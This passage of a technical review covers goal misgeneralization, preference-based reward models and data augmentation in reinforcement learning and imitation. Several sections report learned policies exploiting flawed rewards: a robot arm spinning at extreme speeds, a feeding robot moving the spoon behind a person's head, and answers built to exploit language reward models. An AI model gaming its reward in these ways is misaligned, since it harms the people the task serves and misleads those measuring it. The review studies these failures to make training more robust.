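In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents with the right goal when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. Plain randomization needed 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every percentage tested above zero. With practical estimates of regret, though, each method's agents learned the wrong goal below some percentage, and maps of individual agents' performance showed some cheese positions where they still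 failed.

Longer training only partly substituted for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, plain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower percentages, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese environments, because it also had to run the agent in levels only to estimate its regret.

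The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than plain randomization. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return in them by luck. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never scored more than 1, the estimate uses 1 as the best possible return. An agent that keeps scoring 1 then appears to have no regret, although its true regret is 2, and the program drops the level that would have corrected its goal. These errors seem to have been more harmful with ACCEL because it has more freedom to fill the store with edited levels. Exact regret solved the problem, but nobody can compute the best possible return for a household robot by listing every order of actions.

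#### What the method takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not require the designer to know the proxy goal in advance, but they assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels. Even the regret-based methods failed when none of the training levels were distinguishing and edits could not create any. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing levels even if the original distribution had none, but someone still had to decide that those things could change. If a designer allows only wall colours and lighting to vary, the program cannot find a level in which a corner-seeking mouse has high regret.

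They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is harder in unusual situations that the reward's designer did not anticipate, and a reward model learned from human data can itself misgeneralize. Suppose a robot's reward model gives full reward for reaching the shelf where the mug usually stands. If the simulator moves the mug and the robot still goes to the shelf, its measured regret is zero, which gives the program no basis for training it on that level again.

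## Augmentation when the reward is learned from human data

A reward model can learn to score behaviour by the wrong features before the agent starts to train. If it does, even an agent that earns the highest possible score does the wrong thing. Designers also use augmentation when training reward models, but each training example comes with a person's judgement, so an alteration is safe only if the person would have judged the altered version the same way.

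### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two clips of behaviour they prefer than to give each clip a score. To learn from such comparisons, designers train a reward model r that gives every step a number and adds up the numbers over the clip. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the totals for clips A and B into the probability that a person prefers B:

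P(B ≻ A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If r(A) is 1 and r(B) is 2, the probability that the person chooses B is 0.73. If r(B) rises to 4, the probability rises to 0.95. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P for the clip the person chose, averaged over all labelled pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses r in place of a hand-written reward.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each answer carries at most one bit of information, so many different rewards can fit the same answers. In their example, a person who wants a box big enough for toys always prefers the large red box to the small blue one. A reward model can fit every answer using only colour, and it may then score a small red box above a large blue one.

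### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how badly a learned reward can fail under favorable conditions. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program used the true reward to compare every pair among 324 recorded trajectories, which gave 52,326 error-free preferences. The researchers then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one. The table gives the results in percent.

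| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy 45.0 on average and the good one only 3.4, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not to blame. The bad policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. High joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy exploited this by reaching speeds far outside the range in that data. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model improved performance drastically.

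The same remedy did not help with feeding, where the error involved a relevant feature. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave even more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head. In principle, an augmentation could correct this by mirroring the spoon's position around the mouth and keeping the label, since the distance stays the same, but the designer would have to suspect the error first.

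Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model was also harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 percent, even though it could not observe the food either. An augmentation can therefore hide a detail that the reward model needs even if the policy does not.

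Accuracy on new pairs was a poor predictor of these failures. When the labels included simulated human errors, some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data that reached 98.5 percent. An augmentation that raises a reward model's accuracy may therefore not improve the resulting policy.

### Altering both clips and keeping the label

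Augmentation of preference data usually follows four steps:

1. The program takes a pair of clips and the person's answer.
2. It alters each clip in a way that should not change which one the person prefers.
3. It attaches the original answer to the altered pair.
4. It updates the reward model on that pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

A person labels each example once, and the network trains on many augmented versions of it with the same label. Any mistake in the label carries over to every version.

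*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied this procedure with temporal cropping, which shortens the clips. Each clip starts with 60 steps. The program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps for both clips, then a separate starting point for each, and keeps that many steps from there. The lengths must match because the reward model adds up rewards over time, so a longer clip could score higher just by being longer. One labelled pair yields 1,441 different cropped pairs.

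SURF also creates extra labels. When the reward model predicts with at least 99 percent confidence (99.9 percent in some tasks) which of two unlabelled clips the person would prefer, SURF uses that prediction as a label. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 comparisons matched an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500 to do about as well. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, cropping and extra labels each improved on PEBBLE, and the two together did best. Adding random noise to the recorded states lowered performance, even though the labels stayed the same.

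Cropping keeps a preference label valid only if the removed steps did not determine the person's choice. Suppose a person prefers clip B because the robot in clip A spills coffee in its last five steps. If a crop removes those steps, neither clip shows a spill, but B is still labelled as preferred. The reward model then has to fit that label using some other difference between the clips. Park and colleagues also tested wider variation in crop length on the walking task. Performance was slightly lower with four times the usual variation than with twice the usual variation, but still better than without cropping.

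These results show that augmentation can save human effort, but not that the reward generalizes better. Park and colleagues trained and tested the agents in the same environments, and a program answered the preference questions using the true reward. Temporal cropping also leaves colours and backgrounds unchanged, so a preferred box that is red in the original clip stays red in every crop.

#### Altering the two clips separately

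Applying the same change in appearance to both clips can leave the reward model sensitive to that change, because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on r(B) − r(A). Suppose the reward model gives every clip five points less when the room is dark. If the program always darkens both clips, the two penalties cancel and the loss does not change, so the model can keep the penalty. A robot trained on this reward could then learn to turn on the lights for extra reward.

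If the program draws the lighting separately for each clip, some pairs contain a dark clip and a bright one, and the penalty makes the model's predictions worse. Separate draws therefore push the reward itself towards invariance to lighting, while shared draws only preserve the clips' ranking.

### Discriminators that recognise the demonstrations

A reward can also come from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's observations from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for observations that look like the expert's. In the version that Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) use in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, D(s) is the estimated probability that observation s comes from the expert. The discriminator maximises

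E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))],

and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D(s)). The reward is 0.69 when the discriminator cannot tell the two apart (D = 0.5) and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure that the observation comes from the agent.

As the agent improves, its behaviour looks more like the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences. If it finds one that the agent cannot control, the agent gets almost no reward however well it behaves. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes such a case, in which the expert's and agent's videos had different backgrounds. A discriminator that used the whole image gave the agent's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's.

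Such a difference can exist even when the surroundings are identical. Żołna and colleagues recorded 100 human demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a red block, with two other blocks on the table. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, but it classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. Starting the agent's episodes from the demonstrators' block positions made this cue useless, and the agent did much better.

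#### How much augmentation helped

The discriminator in this experiment already trained on augmented images, with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, random crops and rotations, and added noise. None of these changes moves one block relative to another, so the starting layout remained recognisable. Stronger regularization of this kind could not solve the problem, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to determine whether the arm has lifted it.

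Żołna and colleagues therefore penalised the discriminator if it could distinguish the first ten frames of the demonstrations, before any progress on the task, from the first ten frames of the agent's episodes, which also showed no progress. The designer does not have to list the irrelevant features, but must correctly assume that the early frames contain no information about the task.

The next table gives the approximate best reward, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods also end the agent's episodes early to keep successful behaviour rare in its data.

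| Task and method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Red block only, standard discriminator | 165 | 115 |
| Red block only, with penalty | 155 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks, standard discriminator | 30 | 5 |
| Two extra blocks, with penalty | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation and the penalty each achieved little alone but worked well together. Augmentation also did not remove a difference in colour. When the expert's gripper was light and the agent's was dark, the agent trained with the standard discriminator got worse at lifting the block, even though augmentation varied the brightness and contrast of the images. Those changes affect the whole image, so the gripper may still have stood out against its surroundings.

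Random cropping has helped in simpler scenes. In *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs*, Cheng, Shen and Tao (2021) cropped both the expert's and the agent's images. Without cropping, the agent reached only about a quarter of its usual performance on a cart-pole swing-up task. The actor and critic also learned from the cropped images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better reward. The agent's surroundings matched the expert's, so this too is evidence of more efficient learning rather than of a reward that works in other surroundings.

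### Edits that should change the score

A reward model trained only on alterations that keep the label can learn to ignore details that should change the label. Recent work on robots therefore adds alterations that do change it. *RoboReward* (2026) starts from recordings that mostly show successes. It creates failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot did not follow, and examples of partial progress by cutting successful videos short.

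SURF keeps the original label when it cuts clips short, while *RoboReward* changes it. Both choices can be right because SURF's label records which of two equally shortened clips is better, whereas *RoboReward*'s label records whether a single clip shows a finished task.

The *RoboReward* benchmark tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes. The general-purpose models were not yet reliable as reward models in all settings. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the new RoboReward data, scored short tasks more accurately than larger general-purpose models. The benchmark's episodes come from the same collection as the training data, so this result provides little evidence about the models' accuracy with unfamiliar robots or homes.

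Edits can also target a single moment. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to make small changes to a preferred robot trajectory, such as adding a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. The rest of the movement stays the same and the altered trajectory is treated as slightly worse, so the reward model can learn which part of the behaviour led to the preference.

#### Reward models for language models

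In language models, the irrelevant cue is often length or formatting. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) created extra comparisons by shuffling answers between prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie. Long or neatly formatted answers are therefore sometimes labelled worse, so style predicts the label less well. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. Liu and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to about a tenth of the preferred training answers. When the reward models then had to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, the one trained with shuffled answers chose answers containing the phrase less often. Training a language model on the judgements of a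 reward model trained with shuffled answers reduced the average length of its answers from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and raised its win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length, from 33 to 52 percent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the shuffling effective.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model for both sensitivity and invariance. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs place two answers under an unrelated question and count as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is smallest when the scores are equal. With one base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8 percent,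 compared with 82.5 for Liu and colleagues' method. The new method also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, without having trained on them. Paraphrases can also supply ties, though rewording can accidentally change the content. Training with paraphrase ties worked better than training without ties, but ties from unrelated questions gave better results on RewardBench.

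### Fewer labels or better generalization

Testing a reward model on more of the same data cannot show whether it relies on a cue that predicts the label throughout that data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which a model had to pick the odd item out of five foods. If four were always fruits in training, choosing the item that was not a fruit always gave the right answer. On other kinds of food, models trained this way often did no better than guessing. To measure generalization, researchers have to test the reward model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, and then check how a policy trained with that reward behaves.

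The language studies come closest to this. Srivastava and colleagues changed the wording at test time, and Liu and colleagues trained policies on their reward model's judgements. The improvement is still partial. When the wording changed, the accuracy of Srivastava and colleagues' model fell by 19.8 percent, only slightly less than the 21.5 percent fall for Liu and colleagues' method. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight language reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits a reward model's weaknesses, and found severe failures on some kinds of exploit.

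For robots, the clearest test reverses the cue but does not rely on augmentation. Hwang and colleagues tied an object's colour to its size in the training comparisons and swapped the colours in the test. Their method adds a short reason to each answer, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language encoder turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the method splits the clip's embedding φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

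φ∥ = (φᵀψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward from φ∥ has to explain the preference. In one version, a penalty pushes the reward from φ⊥ to be equal for both clips, which makes the reward invariant to anything the reason doesn't mention. Across tests with shifted data, the reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods.

A designer could also break the link by recolouring each box at random and keeping the labels. The person would not need to add any words, but, as with the yellow line in the maze, the designer would first have to decide that colour does not matter.

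## How an imposed invariance can erase a feature that matters

Recolouring boxes at random teaches a reward model to ignore colour, which is harmless unless someone cares what colour the box is. In that case, the invariance erases a feature that the agent needs. This can happen in three ways, each of which does a different kind of damage. The alteration can remove the feature from the image, the loss can penalise the network for using a feature that is still there, or the alteration can change the right answer while the program keeps the old one.

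### When the alteration removes the feature

Suppose the laptop on the desk fills the leftmost 8 columns of an image 100 pixels wide, and the program cuts out a random patch 84 pixels wide. The patch can start at any of 17 columns, and 9 of those leave the laptop out completely. The stored action and reward stay the same, so the network often trains on images in which the arm makes a detour around an apparently empty desk. Random cropping weakens the link between laptop and detour, but the network can still learn it from the other patches. It could not learn the link if a fixed crop removed those 8 columns from every image, in training and in use.

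Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to augmentations that treat every pixel alike. These can mask or destroy the regions on which a decision depends, and the risk grows with the strength of the augmentation. Random crops work well on simulated control tasks partly because the robot is in the middle of the frame, so the crop removes mostly background. Important objects may not be centered in a home robot's camera view. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that augmentations unsuited to the task can interfere with learning critical features.

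### When the loss penalises the use of a feature

A network can learn to disregard a colour that every image shows clearly, and consistency penalties encourage this directly. *rQdia* (Lerman and Bi, 2025), for example, adds to the usual loss the squared difference between the Q-values of an image and those of its altered copy, averaged over a batch of actions. It only shifts images by up to four pixels, which seldom conflicts with the task, but a penalty over colour changes can conflict badly when the task depends on colour.

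Suppose red objects are worth 1 and blue ones 0, both are equally common, and the alteration swaps the two colours. Let p be the reward that the network predicts for a red object and q the reward it predicts for a blue one. Training minimises

½(p − 1)² + ½q² + λ(p − q)²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero:

(p − 1) + 2λ(p − q) = 0 and q − 2λ(p − q) = 0.

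Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

p − q = 1/(1 + 4λ).

Adding them gives p + q = 1. Without a penalty, the predictions are correct, at 1 and 0. At λ = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2, and at λ = 10 the gap is about 0.02. As λ grows, both predictions approach 0.5, so the predicted reward depends less and less on colour. More data would not help, because these values are the exact minimum of the loss.

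The red object scores higher than the blue one at any finite λ, so a test that only checks their order would miss the error. The error matters when the agent has to weigh colour against something else. If the red object is farther away and the extra time to fetch it carries a penalty of 0.3, red is still the better choice under the true reward, by 0.7 to 0. At λ = 1, the learned reward minus the penalty is 0.3 for the red object, compared with 0.4 for the blue one, so the agent brings the blue one. This happens whenever λ exceeds about 0.58.

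Lerman and Bi's own results provide little evidence about erasure. Adding their penalty to DrQ lowered the score on one simulated task, finger spin, and they do not know why. A four-pixel shift hides very little, so there is no particular reason to think a lost feature was the cause.

#### Orientation and colour in image classification

Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of erasure in computer vision in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). They trained an encoder on about 125,000 photographs from 100 categories with a contrastive loss like CURL's, which pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to tell whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

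Accuracy on orientation was 61.1 percent when the encoder was trained without rotations and 43.3 percent when it was trained with them, while guessing would give 25 percent. Training with rotations also slightly reduced accuracy on object recognition, from 81.0 to 79.4 percent. In another version, both copies always had the same rotation, so the loss did not pull differently rotated copies together. Accuracy on orientation was still only 45.5 percent, so the pull between copies cannot be the whole explanation.

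The same invariance can hurt one task and help another, so designers who train an encoder before the task is chosen have to guess what the task will need. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network that kept separate features for colour, rotation and texture. A classifier using only the features invariant to all three correctly identified 38.5 percent of photographs in a test with 1,010 species. Adding the colour-sensitive features raised this to 42.9 percent, and adding the texture-sensitive ones instead raised it to 43.0 percent. But on photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the texture-sensitive features lowered accuracy from 48.0 to 44.1 percent.

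#### Robots that stop using colour

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found that augmentation can make vision-language-action models nearly colour-blind. They wanted robots to cope with unusual lighting, so they trained models on images with random changes in saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue. The hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction, enough to turn any hue into any other. The models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The last figure is instead the highest rate they report for augmented models.

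| Test | No augmentation | Augmentation including hue |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial, normal light | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| LIBERO-Object, normal light | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| LIBERO-10, normal light | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, random spotlight | 15.4 | 77.4 |
| LIBERO-Object, random spotlight | 7.8 | 91.6 |
| LIBERO-10, random spotlight | 22.4 | 49.2 |
| Real arm, choosing a red or a blue ball | 78.8 | 48.8 |

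In simulation, the augmentation greatly improved performance under spotlights and reduced it only slightly under normal light, except on LIBERO-10, where the loss was larger. Those results alone would probably lead a reader to adopt it. On the real arm, however, the augmented models did no better than chance (about 50 percent) at picking the ball named in the instruction from two that differed only in colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to grayscale, augmented models still succeeded in up to 90.5 percent of attempts.

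The hue changes appear to be responsible. A model trained with the same changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not to hue, chose and moved the right ball in 95.0 percent of 80 trials.

The models had to produce the same recorded movement for every hue, which has a similar effect to the consistency penalty that this training lacked. As with Mozifian and colleagues' red goal, the recolouring made some examples wrong, because a ball described as red in the instruction could now look blue.

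### When the right answer changes but the label does not

Lerman and Bi give the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right. If its images are rotated, they may no longer match the stored reward. When the program turns a clip upside down, a rightward movement appears leftward, but the stored reward is still 1.

Suppose movements to the right and to the left are equally common, and the program turns a share s of the clips upside down. Of the clips that now appear to show rightward movement, a share 1 − s have the label 1, so the model minimizes squared error by predicting 1 − s for apparent rightward movement and s for apparent leftward movement. At s = 0.4 the gap between these predictions is 0.2, the same as with the colour penalty at λ = 1. At s = 0.5 the gap is zero, and above that the model gives more reward for moving left. Outdated labels can therefore reverse the gap, while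 a consistency penalty like the one above only shrinks it. The network can avoid the error if something else in the image, such as the position of the floor, shows that the clip is upside down.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves a general version. Suppose that for some altered images T(x), the true answer f*(T(x)) differs from the stored label y. If the trained network f fits all the altered examples perfectly, then f(T(x)) = y, so it is wrong about those images. A larger network does not fix this, because it only fits the wrong labels more closely.

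#### Averages that hide the harm

Balestriero and colleagues then looked for this effect in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with random crops, and gradually lowered the smallest permitted crop from the whole image to 8 percent of it. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68 to 46 percent on barn spiders and from 62 to 40 percent on academic gowns, averaged over 20 training runs. They also froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features to identify 10,000 species. Allowing smaller crops when training the original network lowered accuracy on one species from 70 to 30 percent.

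These are extreme cases. For 2.6 percent of the ImageNet categories, a statistical test at the 99 percent level rejected the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. With two newer network designs, the figure was 0.7 percent or less. For weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and assumes nothing about images, it was 15.3 percent with ResNet-50. Uneven harm therefore doesn't by itself prove that an invariance is mistaken.

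Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that the original labels made the problem look worse than it was. Many ImageNet photographs fit several categories, but the standard test accepts only one answer. When they accepted every plausible answer, the number of categories that lost more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy.

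Some of the remaining harm fits the theorem well. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Cropping images of cars thus harms the "wheel" category. An earlier attempt to fix such losses turned off augmentation for the categories that suffered. It failed, which makes sense if other categories cause the confusion. A designer who checks only the object that an augmentation alters can miss this harm.

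#### A target in the wrong place

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, tested how outdated action labels affect simulated robot arms trained by imitation. They re-rendered recorded demonstrations of seven tasks so that the wrist camera showed the target object 10 centimetres from its true position, but kept the recorded actions. Success fell by 5.5 points for their main policy, 9.1 points for a version with a third camera, and 8.5 points for a policy with a different design. The 5.5-point drop depends heavily on one task, and the 8.5-point drop may partly reflect a difference between training machines.

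The losses may have been modest because the main camera still showed the object in the right place and the training data also contained an unaltered copy of each demonstration. By comparison, policies trained without displaced objects lost 33.3 points when tested with a 10-centimetre displacement.

Jiang and colleagues also displaced the object in both views. Success was 3.3 points lower (90 percent credible interval 0.6 to 6.3) when the object was displaced in different directions in the two views than when it was displaced in the same direction. Giving the target a different colour in each view did not clearly lower success compared with giving it the same colour in both. Both groups trained on recoloured targets, so this comparison does not show that recolouring itself was harmless.

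### Invariance to every small change

A designer can require the same output under any change below a certain size, instead of naming a property such as hue. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed how this can go wrong with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 percent of the test images, it would keep giving the answer that was correct for the original image even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

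One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and ordinary images. On the hand-edited digits, the classifier agreed with people 12 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes large enough to change the correct answer.

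The classifier gave the original label to 96 of 100 automatically edited digits. It still agreed with people on 63 of them because many edits had not changed what people saw. When the edits did change people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while five networks built to resist small changes agreed 8 to 27 percent of the time. Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

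The ordinary MNIST test doesn't reveal the problem, because its digits are clean and centred and few, if any, look like the edited images. LIBERO's simulated tasks also didn't reveal that the robots were colour-blind, because the robots could complete most of them without using colour.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple measure of the size of a change to an image can solve this. If two images with the same meaning were always closer together under some distance measure than two with different meanings, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole task, so a designer can't find a safe strength for an augmentation without knowing the task.

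Augmenting the training images with small rotations and shifts, which do not change the digit shown, reduced the problem, and the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Why a blind reward model is worse than a blind policy

The consequences of losing a feature depend on which network loses it. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee. Carrying the mug over a laptop reduces the reward by 0.3 for expected damage, and going around reduces it by 0.1 for the extra time. Half the desks have laptops. A robot that can see the laptops goes straight across empty desks and around the others, for an average reward of 0.95.

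If the policy cannot detect laptops but trains on the true reward, it has to treat all desks alike. Always going straight earns 0.85 on average and always going around earns 0.9, so it learns to go around. It wastes some time but does not endanger laptops, and the lower return shows that something is missing. An engineer can compare this return with the return under another augmentation, or use an automatic method, such as that of Raileanu and colleagues, to drop the transformation. Both approaches work only if some training desks have laptops.

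If the reward model cannot detect laptops, it scores the direct route at 1.0 and the detour at 0.9 on every desk. A policy trained on this reward goes straight over the laptops, even if its own encoder represents them perfectly. Its measured return is 1.0, while a policy that detoured only around laptops would get 0.95, so the harmful policy looks better by the engineer's main measure of progress. The reward does not encourage crossing laptops, but it does not penalize it either, so the robot will cross them for any saving in time or energy. Further training makes it take the harmful route more consistently.

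A critic that loses the feature is less dangerous. It estimates the same value with or without a laptop, so the actor gets poorer feedback, but the critic's targets and the measured return still include the true reward.

Tien and colleagues' feeding experiment comes close to testing this difference directly. Hiding the food from the reward model ruined the robot's behaviour, but hiding it from a policy trained on the true reward did not. They left the food out of the networks' inputs instead of using augmentation, but a network trained to ignore the food would lack the same information. The robot studies by Watanabe and Jiang cannot test the difference because imitation involves no reward.

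A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons reveals little about this kind of error, as Tien and colleagues also found. Suppose the laptop determines the person's answer in 2 percent of the comparisons, and the model gets all the others right. A model that can't detect the laptop has to guess in that 2 percent and is right half the time, so its accuracy is 99 percent. If no laptop appears in the comparisons, its accuracy is 100 percent. Someone who cares about the laptop can then discover the error only by watching what the robot does.

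## Methods that separate changes to ignore from changes to act on

An augmentation that never alters an object cannot train a policy to ignore it. Several methods therefore alter only the parts of an image that seem irrelevant, and some also train the policy to act differently when something relevant changes. Each method needs information about what is relevant, which may come from the policy's own behaviour, the reward, a simulator's object labels or the wording of an instruction.

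### Protecting the pixels that affect the action

Yuan and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind in 2022, called Task-Aware Lipschitz Data Augmentation, or TLDA. It finds the pixels to protect by blurring small patches and measuring how much the policy's actions change:

1. The program blurs the observation o and pastes the blurred version over one patch of the original, centred on pixel (i,j). Call the result Φ(o,i,j).
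2. It runs the policy on both images and divides the change in the action distribution by the change in the image: K_ij = D(π(·|Φ(o,i,j)), π(·|o)) / d(Φ(o,i,j), o).
3. It repeats this across the image and takes the mean of all the K values.
4. It builds a mask M that is 1 wherever K is at least the mean and 0 elsewhere.
5. It applies a strong augmentation to the whole image, giving o′, and combines the two versions as õ = M⊙o + (1 − M)⊙o′, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

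The final image keeps its original pixels wherever blurring had a large effect on the action. To save time, Yuan and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel. They also left out the denominator, because blurring a patch changes the image by roughly the same amount wherever the patch is. The critic trains on clean and altered images with the same target, as in SVEA.

The name refers to the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. Yuan and colleagues prove that a smaller constant K for the policy gives a tighter limit on how far an augmentation φ can shift the Q-values:

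|Q(o,a) − Q(φ(o),a)| ≤ 2r_max(K·d_max + 1)/(1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest reward and d_max is the largest change the augmentation makes to an image. This limit gives no practical assurance. Even at K = 0 the right-hand side is 2r_max/(1 − γ), and no two Q-values can differ by more than that anyway. The case for the method rests on its experiments.

In those experiments, TLDA scored highest in 7 of 10 DeepMind Control Suite tests with recoloured scenes or video backgrounds. On the walking task with video backgrounds, TLDA scored 873 with random convolution and 868 with overlays, while SVEA scored 612 and 819, so TLDA depended much less on the choice of transformation. Protecting random patches instead of the sensitive ones hindered learning in some tasks, which suggests that the choice of pixels mattered. In a driving simulator, agents trained in other weather were tested at noon on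 a wet road. TLDA agents covered 100 metres in 18 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for SVEA, although neither drove well.

Harder tests have since superseded these results. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for nine methods on a version of the benchmark with more disruptive video backgrounds. TLDA scored below SVEA on four of the five tasks, and on the walking task it scored 271, while the best method scored 739.

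#### When the policy responds to the wrong things

TLDA's measure of relevance depends on the current policy, so it can miss objects that the policy wrongly ignores. Suppose that blurring the gripper gives K = 0.9, the mug 0.7, the laptop 0.1 and the wall 0.1, and that each takes up the same share of the image. The mean is 0.45, so TLDA protects the gripper and the mug but alters the laptop and the wall. If the policy should be attending to the laptop, this does not help it learn to do so. If the reward penalises crossing laptops, the policy may still learn about them from the clean images, and K will then rise. TLDA therefore protects the laptop only after the policy has learned that it matters, and never does so if the reward does not depend on laptops.

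TLDA can also preserve a misleading feature. If an agent in CoinRun uses the end wall to decide where to go, blurring the wall changes its actions but blurring the coin does not, so TLDA would preserve the wall and alter the coin.

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, measure nearly the same quantity and draw the opposite conclusion. They train simulated robots by imitation and alter the lighting or background, add distracting objects, or lay a patch of cloth under the objects. They treat a large resulting change in the policy's action as a fault to repair. Across 22 such conditions, robots whose actions changed more tended to fail more often, with rank correlations of 0.95 for stacking cubes and 0.88 for passing a cube between two arms.

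Fine-tuning the policy on 20 altered examples, chosen to cover different kinds of large response, raised success at passing the cube in altered scenes from 30 to 96 percent, while 20 random examples raised it to 56 percent. A much larger number of random examples did as well as the selected ones, so the benefit of selection was that fewer examples were needed.

The two interpretations are compatible because D'urso and colleagues chose their edits by hand so that the correct action stayed the same, whereas the patches TLDA blurs may or may not affect which action is correct. If blurring a mug's shadow changes the robot's action, the size of the change doesn't show whether the robot is using the shadow to locate the mug or has picked up a false cue. D'urso and colleagues also point out that a shadow or a surface texture can be irrelevant in one state and crucial in another, so a fixed list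 of nuisances may be wrong for part of a task.

### Removing irrelevant detail from the policy's input

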